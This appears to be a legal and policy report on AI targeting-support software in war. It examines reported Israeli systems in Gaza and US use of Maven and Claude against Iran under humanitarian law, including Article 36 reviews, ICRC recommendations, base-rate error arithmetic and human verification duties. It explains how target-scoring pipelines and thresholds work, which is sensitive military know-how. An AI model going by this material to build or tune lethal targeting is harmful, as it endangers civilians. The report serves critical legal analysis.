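# Regulating AI decision-support systems for military targeting under international humanitarian law

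## What AI targeting tools do and how they have been used

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to turn data into analyses, predictions or recommendations for a human decision-maker. Armed forces also use AI for logistics, surveillance and cyber operations, but this report covers only software that helps officers decide whom or what to attack. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs those attacks, limits how parties fight armed conflicts and protects people who do not, or no longer, take part in the fighting. Israel has used such software in Gaza and the United States has used it in Iran, and both militaries acknowledge this. The dispute is about how much the software determined in practice and how closely anyone checked it.

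### From data to strike

A recommendation starts with the collection of satellite and drone images, intercepted calls, phone locations, informants' reports, captured documents and social media posts. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military, takes in more than 150 data sources, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in Jewish World Review.

The software then searches this material for patterns. A model trained on labelled images marks objects in new images that look like a missile launcher or a radar. The software can also score people. Developers supply records of known fighters, and the software finds the features those records share and scores other people by how closely their records match. An officer sets a threshold, and people who score above it become candidates for attack. Lowering the threshold makes the list longer and the average match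 weaker.

Armies differ in how they process a candidate target next. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the US sequence, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A "weaponeer" pairs targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff send orders to the units that will fly the missions. Maven can speed up several of these stages because it generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage afterwards.

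Before a planned strike, staff also estimate how many civilians it will probably kill or injure. They consider who lives in the building, when people are at home and how far the blast will reach, and they can choose a smaller weapon, wait, or abandon the target. Software can supply figures for this estimate too. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. If it goes ahead, staff may put the same target back on the list or add a new one after the damage assessment.

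The tools along this chain produce descriptive, predictive and prescriptive outputs. A descriptive output reports what the data contain, such as that a vehicle stood in a certain place at noon or that two phones were in contact, and an analyst can check it against another sensor. A predictive output estimates something nobody has observed, such as that a man is probably a fighter or that a house probably holds ten people. To check it, an analyst needs to know which features produced the estimate and how often such estimates are wrong. A prescriptive output recommends an action, such as which site to strike first, with which bomb and from which unit. The descriptions and predictions behind the recommendation may no longer be visible at that stage. Maven combines all three kinds of output on one screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's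 chief digital and AI officer, as telling a conference that commanders can now go from identifying a target to choosing a course of action to "actioning that target, all from one system".

An AI-DSS is not an autonomous weapon, because a person must still give the order. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the neutral humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to protect people in armed conflict and to promote IHL. Its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI defines autonomous weapon systems as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An AI-DSS falls outside that definition whether the officer giving the order studies its recommendation for an hour or glances at it for ten seconds, so rules written for autonomous weapons could miss these tools altogether. The ICRC still counts them among the three military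 uses of AI that pose significant risks, because the systems can be unreliable and people may rely on them too much.

### The rules, and the states they bind

Three principles govern any attack, whatever tool helped to plan it. Distinction allows a party to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The principle of precautions in attack requires a party to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify a target, and choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm.

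The main written version of these rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. Israel never signed it, and the United States signed but has not ratified it. Iran has not ratified it either, so the treaty itself does not govern the Israeli and American attacks described below.

The rules of customary law bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary IHL classes distinction, the ban on indiscriminate attacks, proportionality and the main precautions as customary, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. The United States has criticised the study's method, and both it and Israel dispute how far some of the detailed rules reach, but both accept the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Israel's Supreme Court applied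 distinction and proportionality as customary law in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. The Israel Defense Forces' account of their targeting, IDF (2024), includes feasible precautions and a proportionality assessment among the obligations before a strike. The arguments over Gaza and Iran are therefore much more about facts than about which treaty applies.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Much of what outsiders know about Israel's tools comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call. The first, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared on 30 November 2023 and relied on seven unnamed current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. It described Habsora ("the Gospel"), which recommends buildings as targets, including private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad live. One former officer said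 that a person checks the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Another source, from the unit that prepares targets, said that superiors judged its staff by how many they produced.

The pace of Israeli targeting in Gaza has increased. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that Israel used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system generated 100 a day in the 2021 operation. By the IDF's count, its forces attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014, they attacked at most 6,231, or about 120 a day.

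Five sources told +972 Magazine that target files stated in advance how many civilians an attack on a home would probably kill. By their account, commanders then set a limit. Under "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers could strike any target whose file listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths. If this is accurate, the software lengthened the list of targets but people decided how many civilian deaths to accept for each one, so many of the deaths were not machine errors.

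Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, published in +972 Magazine on 3 April 2024, describes software that nominates people as targets. Its sources are six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved with the tools. They described a program that draws on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. It learns from records of known operatives. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, does not name Lavender but gives examples of the features such a machine could use: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often.

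Four of the officers said that about 37,000 people were marked. One of them, whom the magazine calls B., said that this was the peak and that the number depended on how the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, police officers and civil defence workers were marked too.

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found roughly 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers act on the list without looking at the intelligence behind it. For suspected junior militants, officers only had to check that the target was male, since the groups' military wings have no women. B. spent about "20 seconds" on this check. It could not catch what B. called the most frequent mistake, which occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man".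 Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, and the air force bombed him there.

The 10 per cent error rate may not apply to all 37,000 names. If it does, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though not necessarily attacked. A sample of several hundred can establish an error rate to within a few percentage points, but only for the list from which staff drew it. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran short, and the share of errors was probably higher at that threshold. It is also unclear what the staff tested. The magazine describes the 90 per cent in one passage as accuracy about a person's affiliation with Hamas and in another as accuracy about membership of its military wing. The law depends on membership of the military wing, because Hamas also ran a government and working for a ministry does not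 make someone a lawful target. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, which would make the software more likely to mark government employees as members of the military wing.

Two officers also said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative whom Lavender marked, and that it several times approved more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. B. recalled that the limit for junior operatives fell from 15 to five after a week and then rose again. The magazine compares this with a remark by the US general Peter Gersten that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero in the campaign against Islamic State. Such a limit can be lawful if it is applied in addition to the proportionality assessment, which compares the civilian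 harm and military advantage expected from a particular attack. The officers described it as a substitute for that assessment.

### Israel's answer, and what others have confirmed

The IDF rejected this account. In a statement published by The Guardian (*Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

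A longer description, first published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, sets out the procedure. Habsora suggests objects that an analyst might examine. The analyst must independently test the basis of the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike after an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm. Neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target. The IDF says that the tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error. It also says that media claims that the systems select targets autonomously, and that the army uses them to strike in breach of international law, are "completely false".

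The first of those denials does not address the officers' allegation, which was that people approved the machine's output almost automatically, not that it acted alone. Other parts of the denial are hard to reconcile with earlier Israeli statements. In November 2023 the IDF Spokesperson said that Habsora allowed the use of "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", and OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) likewise reported that the military said it used AI to select many targets in real time. +972 Magazine also obtained a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, while insisting that people take the final decisions. This is prediction in the ordinary sense of the word, although nothing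 in the lecture establishes that the tool was Lavender.

The IDF presents Lavender as descriptive, while the officers present it as a predictive tool whose ratings their units treated as instructions. Both accounts can be true. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) proposes that the IDF is describing the tools' design and the formal procedure, while the officers are describing what happened under pressure in the first weeks. He points out that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second review. He also calculates that the air force's announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours amount to 36 an hour, and roughly estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were available at any one time to review them.

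Cox, a former military lawyer, criticized this reasoning in the comments under the article. Cox wrote that no rule requires a lawyer to see every target file, and that unnamed sources are a weak basis for such a grave charge. In Cox's view, the same facts also fit an army that cares about the law and uses technology to reduce incidental harm. Elliott and Cox also disagreed about Fire Factory, an Israeli planning tool that by one account merges target development with the choice of weapons. Elliott thinks this removes a safeguard, but Cox answered that intelligence and operations staff work better, and more safely for civilians, when they work side by side. Cox has a point about the lawyers. The arithmetic is evidence of haste, but haste alone does not prove a breach, particularly as the IDF had probably validated some of the targets before the war.

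Later reporting has strengthened parts of the officers' account. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. A Washington Post investigation, as summarised by The Jerusalem Post, found that senior IDF figures had argued over the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether recommendations received enough scrutiny. The IDF told The Washington Post that the tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage, according to the version in the NZ Herald. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations. The existence of both tools, their general purpose and the pace of targeting are not in doubt, but the 37,000 names, the 20 seconds and the error rate still come only from unnamed officers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense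 Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* observes that nobody can fully test such claims unless the IDF opens its systems.

### Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". According to DefenseScoop, Cooper said the tools reduced hours or days of work to seconds, but humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper did not name the tools, but Klare reports that other senior officials named Maven and said the Pentagon relied on it to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons.

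Maven began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to sort drone footage using computer vision. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 under pressure from its employees, and Palantir took over. In late 2024 the platform gained Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic.

Claude's part in the Iran strikes is less certain than Maven's. The Wall Street Journal first reported it, and CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* says that two sources confirmed it but that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the model. Accounts of what Claude did differ. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Journal as listing "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". According to The Decoder's summary, The Washington Post reported that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets,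 supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One holds that Claude does not itself recommend targets but links Maven's other components and makes them simpler to operate, and that the functions that fuse data are older than any language model. These accounts may differ less than they seem to. Klare writes that commanders can ask the combined system for a list of, say, radar stations in order of importance. The order of that list affects what gets hit first, whichever component finds the stations.

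In the war's most notorious strike, a US missile hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab on the first day. Counts of the dead range from 156, including 120 children (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), to 175 (Defense One). According to a preliminary US inquiry, the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016, but US intelligence records were never updated.

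Whether AI contributed to the strike is unresolved. Officials told The New York Times in March that human error was the more likely cause. Later reports, summarised by O'Connor, cite US officials who pointed to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. An outdated record would have misled an all-human staff too, but fast software can shorten the time available to compare the record with a recent satellite image. Defense One interprets the strike this way. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

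Earlier US operations provide little evidence that the software makes strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into early US use of military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased when the technology was introduced and found no sign that the technology had reduced it. The timing does not prove that the software caused the increase. As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released the findings that could settle the question for Minab.

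## Testing and legal review before a system is used

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is one of the few rules of IHL that apply in peacetime. It obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A new missile plainly needs this legal review, but states have not agreed whether software that lists people or buildings for someone else to attack also needs one.

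### How a review works

Article 36 does not prescribe a review procedure. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a state may set up a standing committee, convene one when needed, or give the job to a single official. The reviewers need legal expertise above all, so they depend on engineers to explain how a system works and what its tests showed. A state that buys a system must review it itself, even if the seller or another government says it is lawful.

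Reviewers judge the normal or expected use of a system, not every conceivable misuse. They look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts the system, then turn to general rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. They also consider human rights law and environmental law. They can approve the system, reject it, or approve it on conditions that the armed forces then write into their rules of engagement. Buchan argues that a reviewer of "Where's Daddy?", the Israeli tracking program, should warn commanders that strikes on men in their family homes risk excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate of that harm before each one. The reviewer should also tell them to consider waiting or using a less destructive munition.

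Reviewers of ordinary weapons usually leave judgments about distinction and proportionality to the commander, because they depend on the particular attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, McKee and Colclough, two US Army officers who work in military law, write that US reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or falls into a prohibited category. These questions suit shells and gases better than targeting software, because a target list does not itself wound anyone and no treaty bans one. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Rossi therefore argue that reviewers of AI used in targeting should also assess compliance with the rules on attacks. Reviewers would then have to ask how often the system marks civilians as targets and whether its users could notice these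 errors.

### Is a target list a means of warfare?

The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". Most lawyers take a weapon to be an instrument that can carry out an attack, and many states include the whole weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, hold that the review of a missile system should cover a targeting sensor installed as a critical component. By a common definition, a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A method is the way a force uses its weapons.

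Buchan concludes that Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" are means of warfare because they help officers find the people and buildings to attack. They qualify even though a human makes the final decision. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would fall outside the definition.

In *Article 36*, Klaudia Klonowska (2022), a legal scholar who studies military AI, proposed a more selective test. Under this test, a state should review an item if it meets all four criteria: it challenges the application of IHL, is integral to military decision-making, has a significant impact on operations and contributes to critical offensive capabilities. A tool that schedules truck repairs might be integral to decisions and significant for operations, but it raises no questions about whom a force may attack. A tool that ranks people by their resemblance to known fighters meets all four criteria.

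The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats AI built into a weapon as part of the means of warfare, and AI that influences how forces use weapons as part of the method. In its view, a state must review any AI decision-support system that is part of a weapon system or of the process in which the state expects to use one. It advises states to consider reviewing all other AI decision-support systems involved in decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice.

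The United States reads the duty more narrowly. According to Buchan, it reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 US Army definition limits weapon systems to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect", which a scoring program does not have. This narrower reading has some merit. Lawyers long treated "means" as little more than a synonym for "weapons", a human decision comes between the program's list and any attack, and almost everything an army knows can inform an attack. An ICRC blog post (2022) similarly excludes cyber espionage from review because it only collects information.

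The treaty covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, and a narrow reading that excludes decision-support software leaves those words with very little effect. Software that turns intercepted calls into a ranked list of men to bomb also does much more than collect information. The wider reading is better for such tools, though states have not settled the matter. *AWS and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls it "less clear" how far the duty to review covers AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) and notes that states and experts have yet to address the question systematically. The two readings differ less when engineers connect the software to a weapon. SIPRI describes experimental programmes in which an AI-DSS feeds a fire-control system and cues the weapon automatically, and even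 a narrow definition of a weapon system could cover the software in those cases.

### States outside the Protocol, and what states disclose

Because Israel, the United States and Iran are not parties to the Protocol, Article 36 does not bind them as a treaty rule. The argument that it binds them as customary law is weak. Most states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 states known to conduct reviews. The United States has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that legal reviews are "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not call them a customary duty.

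The ICRC finds another basis for the duty to review in Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. These conventions do bind all three states. Buchan agrees that a state cannot meet this obligation if it fields weapons, means or methods without checking them, but considers the resulting duty narrower than Article 36. It would require states to check only compliance with IHL, and only before use rather than from the first study onwards.

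Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. Another directive requires the Pentagon to ensure that the "weapons and information systems" it acquires comply with the law of armed conflict, wording that could cover the Maven Smart System. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, a legal analysis of how the US Army might use Maven, assumes that the Pentagon developed it lawfully and does not examine whether lawyers reviewed it as a targeting tool or what they found. Sources disagree about whether Israel conducts legal reviews. Buchan lists Israel and the United States as the only states outside the Protocol known to conduct them, whereas an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* contrasts the two and credits only the United States with review procedures.

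Outsiders can seldom resolve such conflicts, because states tend to conduct reviews in secret and classify the results. States have real security reasons for this, since a list of the conditions in which a system fails would help an enemy defeat it. But secrecy can also hide the fact that a review was careless or never took place. Some states publish their review method instead. Australia issued a guide in 2024, and France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures. Outsiders can use a published method to criticise the questions a state asks, but not to learn whether a particular system passed.

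### What the ICRC recommends

On 11 April 2025 the ICRC sent its views on military AI to the UN Secretary-General, who had sought them at the General Assembly's request. The annex to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* makes 16 preliminary, non-binding recommendations on AI-DSS to states, the forces that use the systems and their developers. It says that states "must" conduct a legal review, an obligation the ICRC bases on its reading of Article 36, but only that developers "should" test their systems.

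Recommendation 9 addresses whether to use an AI-DSS for a task at all, a decision that comes before any testing. Under it, armed forces should use each system only for the tasks and settings for which it has been rigorously tested and reviewed, and should never build one into nuclear command and control. This is meant to stop forces from adopting a tool for one job and gradually using it for another. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that this already happens, and that forces use many AI applications before they have been properly tested.

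Under recommendation 3, the data should be reliable and should represent the place where the force will use the system, including where civilians are and how they move and behave. A system built from thousands of records of fighters and few of ordinary life may flag anything unfamiliar as suspicious. Recommendation 4 is that developers and users should also look for bias by gender, race, ethnicity or disability and, where feasible, break down their data by sex, age and disability. Otherwise a low average error rate can hide a high one for a particular group. For instance, if most of the known fighters in the training data are young men, the system may raise the score of every young man.

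Recommendation 2, on interfaces, is meant to ensure that users can contest a system's conclusions. The screen should show how the inputs led to the output, how much weight each dataset carried and how current each dataset was, without overwhelming the user with detail. In the strike on the school in Minab, US records were reportedly out of date, and a visible date might have prompted someone to check a newer image.

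The ICRC wants developers to test systems in simulations that include enemy deception and realistic civilian behaviour, because a system that does well on clean data may fail in a war (recommendation 5). They should test again when a system's intended use changes, when a modification alters its function or effects, or when it performs worse than expected in the field (recommendation 6). They should also record the limits of each test and tell users about them, so that nobody mistakes a good result in simulation for evidence from combat. The legal review should also cover the people who will use the system, and should be updated after any new use or significant modification (recommendation 7).

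### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

A reviewer needs to learn from testing what share of the people a system marks are civilians. Suppose that 1,000,000 adults live in a territory and 30,000 of them are fighters. A system that detects 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks only 1 per cent of the civilians would mark 27,000 fighters and 9,700 of the 970,000 civilians. About 26 per cent of the 36,700 people marked would be civilians.

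The developer could truthfully report that the system classifies 98.7 per cent of the population correctly. That figure is high mainly because most people are civilians and the system does not flag most of them. An officer who holds a list of flagged people needs to know what share of them are civilians. If *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *d* the share of fighters detected and *f* the share of civilians wrongly flagged, then the share of flagged people who are civilians is *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. The table shows how this share changes with the population when the system stays the same.

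| Population of 1,000,000 adults | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Civilians among those marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 fighters | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| 10,000 fighters | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 100,000 fighters | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 30,000 people labelled fighters, of whom 10,000 are civilian employees | 18,000 | 18,700 | 51% |

With only 10,000 fighters, more than half of the people on the list are civilians, even though the system's overall accuracy rises slightly, to 98.9 per cent. If a force tests a system in a district with many fighters and then uses it in one with few, the same software will produce a list with a much higher share of civilians.

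In the last row the software marks the same 36,700 people as in the first, but here the developers' "fighters" included 10,000 police officers and ministry staff who belong to no fighting force and take no direct part in hostilities. The system also flags 90 per cent of them, and the test counts these 9,000 errors as successes. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates the stages at which such mistakes can arise. A force first decides which class of people it may lawfully attack, then decides how to classify individuals and which features to use, and finally applies the software. Retraining the model cannot correct a mistake in the legal definition. Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets applies at every stage, so the definition needs checking as well as the code.

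The example shows how much work an apparently accurate system can leave to the people who verify its output. Its numbers are not estimates of the error rate of Lavender or any other real system. The roughly 90 per cent reported for Lavender was the share of names on the list that were correct, not the share of fighters detected. The law sets no maximum error rate, and people still have to verify everyone on such a list.

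### When the system changes after approval

A review covers a system as it was when reviewed. Article 36 applies to "new" means of warfare, and an existing one is usually considered new again after a significant change. Buchan holds that only a material change requires another review. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but modifying defensive cyber software to attack enemy networks would. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, and the United Kingdom says it will review a system again after any change in its use or capability.

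It is hard to sort changes to AI systems into material and immaterial ones. Klonowska's thesis, *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (2026), describes militaries continuously modifying, retraining and fine-tuning their models. In the Amsterdam interview, Klonowska said that engineers do this alongside commanders, that updated systems usually cannot be adequately tested, and that a small change to the code can have big consequences. Often only a test can show whether a change was material, so a rule that requires tests only after material changes is partly circular.

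Some important changes involve no new code. An officer could quickly lower the threshold of the system in the example, so that it detects 95 per cent of the 30,000 fighters but wrongly flags 3 per cent of the civilians. The list would gain 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians. This change alters the system's effects, so under the ICRC's approach it should prompt both a new test and an updated review.

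Armed forces have good reasons to update quickly. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario in which an enemy places tyres on its tanks and the sensors stop recognising them. The software may then need an update within hours, but the US Army sends substantially modified weapons back to one central office for review. The two officers propose that lawyers in the field conduct preliminary reviews, or that the central office approve a base system and leave modifications to regional commands. They are writing about autonomous weapons, but the same delay would affect an AI-DSS. Their proposals would help reviews keep up with software updates, but would also give more of the work to lawyers who, as Buchan warns, may lack both the technical knowledge and access to people who have it. A base approval would be safer if it set a maximum error rate and a fixed test that every later version had to pass.

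A system can also become less accurate without being modified. The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. Civilians also change their behaviour. People who flee bombing move often and may replace lost phones, which are two of the signs of militancy suggested in the Unit 8200 commander's book. A check of the model's code would find no change, even as the system flagged more of these civilians.

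General-purpose models are harder to test and review because their developers did not build them for one task. Vestner and Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), argue that software not made for war should undergo review when a state acquires it for use in conflict. This leaves open what the review should test. A language model that summarises reports reliably may still rank targets badly, and users can give it a new task by typing a different request. SIPRI notes that one US company has already advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and IHL, to help choose the munition for a target. To follow the ICRC's advice on restricting use, a force would have to block every request outside the tasks it had tested.

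### Testing the people as well as the software

Reviewers need not anticipate every misuse, so their decision depends heavily on what they count as expected use. If the written procedure says that an analyst will independently investigate each name, reviewers may approve a system with a high error rate. But if analysts spend only seconds on each name, as officers alleged of Lavender, the approval relied on investigations that do not happen. The ICRC recommends that reviewers also examine users' predictable habits, including automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence.

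Developers could test this by planting known civilians in a practice list, giving analysts the workload and deadlines they would face in war, and counting how many planted names the analysts reject. If analysts caught half of the 9,700 civilians in the first example and rejected no fighters, 4,850 civilians would remain, or about 15 per cent of the approved list. If they approved almost everything, the share would stay close to 26 per cent, and their signatures would make the list look more reliable than it was.

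## Human judgement before each attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duties that come before an attack on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An officer who approves a recommendation from an AI-DSS therefore takes on the whole duty, whatever the software did. Recommendation 1 of the ICRC's 2025 submission is likewise that states and other parties to a conflict "must" preserve human control and judgement in decisions that put people's life, liberty or dignity at risk. Recommendation 11 is that states write doctrine and standard operating procedures to make this happen. These procedures have to specify who checks what, which differs from one legal duty to the next.

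### Verifying the target

Planners must do "everything feasible to verify" that a target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practicable, given both humanitarian and military considerations. In Wolf's reading, a force must carry out a check if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military burden, such as delay, extra staff or missed fighters. Suppose a check would halve the number of civilians on a target list. It would spare ten people per 100 names if 20 of every 100 were civilians, but only one person per 200 names if one in 100 were, and the same burden might then not be justified. A force that has not measured its error rate therefore cannot know which checks it must carry out.

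An AI-DSS can often supply only indirect clues. Frequently changing phones, for example, may correlate with membership of an armed group, but it cannot make someone a lawful target in the way that carrying munitions for the group can. A human has to decide whether the inference holds for the particular person. According to Wolf, a reviewer can catch an error either by checking whether the result seems right given some of the same data, or by applying a test that the software did not use. The reported check that Lavender's targets were male was an independent test, but it could not catch civilian men wrongly marked as targets, because all of them would pass it.

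Recommendation 13 of the ICRC's submission calls for users to assess information from all reasonably available sources and never to treat an AI-DSS output as the sole basis for a legal assessment. The sources also need to be independent of each other, because two reports that rest on the same phone record add little to the record itself.

The duty to verify a target covers where it is as well as whether it may lawfully be attacked. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because its planners mistook the building for another one. Software that classifies a man as a fighter and then tracks his phone can fail at either step. If each step is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, only about 81 per cent of strikes will reach the fighter they were meant for.

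The strike on the school in Minab may have involved a simpler failure, a target record that had gone too long without review. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, who said in a documentary that staff were supposed to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, and that analysts had repeatedly warned their superiors that records were going years without review. If this is accurate, the necessary check was feasible long before the war. Woodcock and Dorsey, like Defense One, think that the speed of AI tools makes outdated records harder to catch. But software could also prevent this error by blocking any target whose record is past its review date.

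### When doubt remains

Under Article 50, in case of doubt whether a person is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 contains a similar presumption for schools, homes and other places normally dedicated to civilian purposes. Feasibility limits how much a force must do to resolve doubt, but it does not limit either presumption, which applies if doubt remains. The United States long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

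The law does not specify how much doubt rules out an attack. In the *Galić* case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably believe, on the information available, that the person was a combatant. A score can contribute to such a belief. But if 90 per cent of the names on a list are correct, a person about whom the officer knows nothing else has a one in ten chance of being a civilian. Attacking that person without making an available check is hard to reconcile with the presumption of civilian status. The attack's legality is more arguable if the officer has exhausted the checks and all the other evidence also indicates that the person is a combatant.

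Software that ranks people always puts someone at the top, even if nobody on the list is a fighter, so a human must decide where the evidence becomes too weak. Wolf describes the military disadvantage of a strict threshold. If people who show every suspicious feature are fighters 99 per cent of the time, but only half of all fighters show every feature, a commander who insists on a full match will miss the other half. Wolf treats the choice of threshold as a question of feasibility. That works for deciding how much to verify, but less well for resolving doubt, because neither the number of fighters who would escape nor a shortage of targets has any bearing on whether a particular person is a fighter.

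### Weighing the civilian harm

If the target is lawful, the commander must still assess proportionality. The usual standard is what a reasonable military commander would decide with the information available at the time. An AI-DSS can estimate how many people are in a building, model the blast and compare munitions. The ICRC notes that some states already use computers to estimate casualties. A human has to decide what the strike would achieve and whether that justifies the harm, and the two cannot be measured in a common unit.

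The commander also needs to interpret the estimate. "Ten expected deaths" might describe a house that almost certainly holds ten people, or one that is equally likely to hold 20 people or nobody. A commander who sees only the average cannot tell these cases apart. In the second case, an hour's observation might avoid the deaths altogether, and the duty to take precautions could require the commander to wait.

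Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that numbers have been displacing this kind of judgement since the Vietnam War. The main example is the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a US commander had to seek a superior's approval. The value was not meant to determine whether a strike was lawful. Dorsey worries that people start to treat such a figure as the acceptable level of harm and adjust their judgement around it, which psychologists call anchoring. The Pentagon had dropped the value from its doctrine by 2018. An AI-DSS could bring the problem back by showing commanders a casualty estimate before they have thought about the strike, and they may stick close to it even when newer information suggests a different figure.

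Dorsey supports this with history and legal reasoning, not with a trial comparing commanders who saw such estimates with commanders who did not. Written estimates also have an advantage over intuition because a force can compare them with the number of people who died, as Dorsey recommends. The argument is therefore much stronger against letting an estimate determine the decision than against letting commanders consider it.

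### Cancelling or suspending an attack

Even after approving an attack, a force must cancel or suspend it under Article 57 if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would probably be excessive. Software can help by monitoring live video, counting the people who enter a building and raising an alarm. Someone with the authority to stop the attack must then receive the alarm in time and decide what to do.

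A tool can also monitor the wrong thing. Officers told +972 Magazine that the air force sometimes bombed a family home after the marked man had left, because time had passed since the alert that he was there. An alert when a target arrives is of little use for this duty without another when he leaves. Forces could make every approval expire after a set time unless an officer renews it with fresh information.

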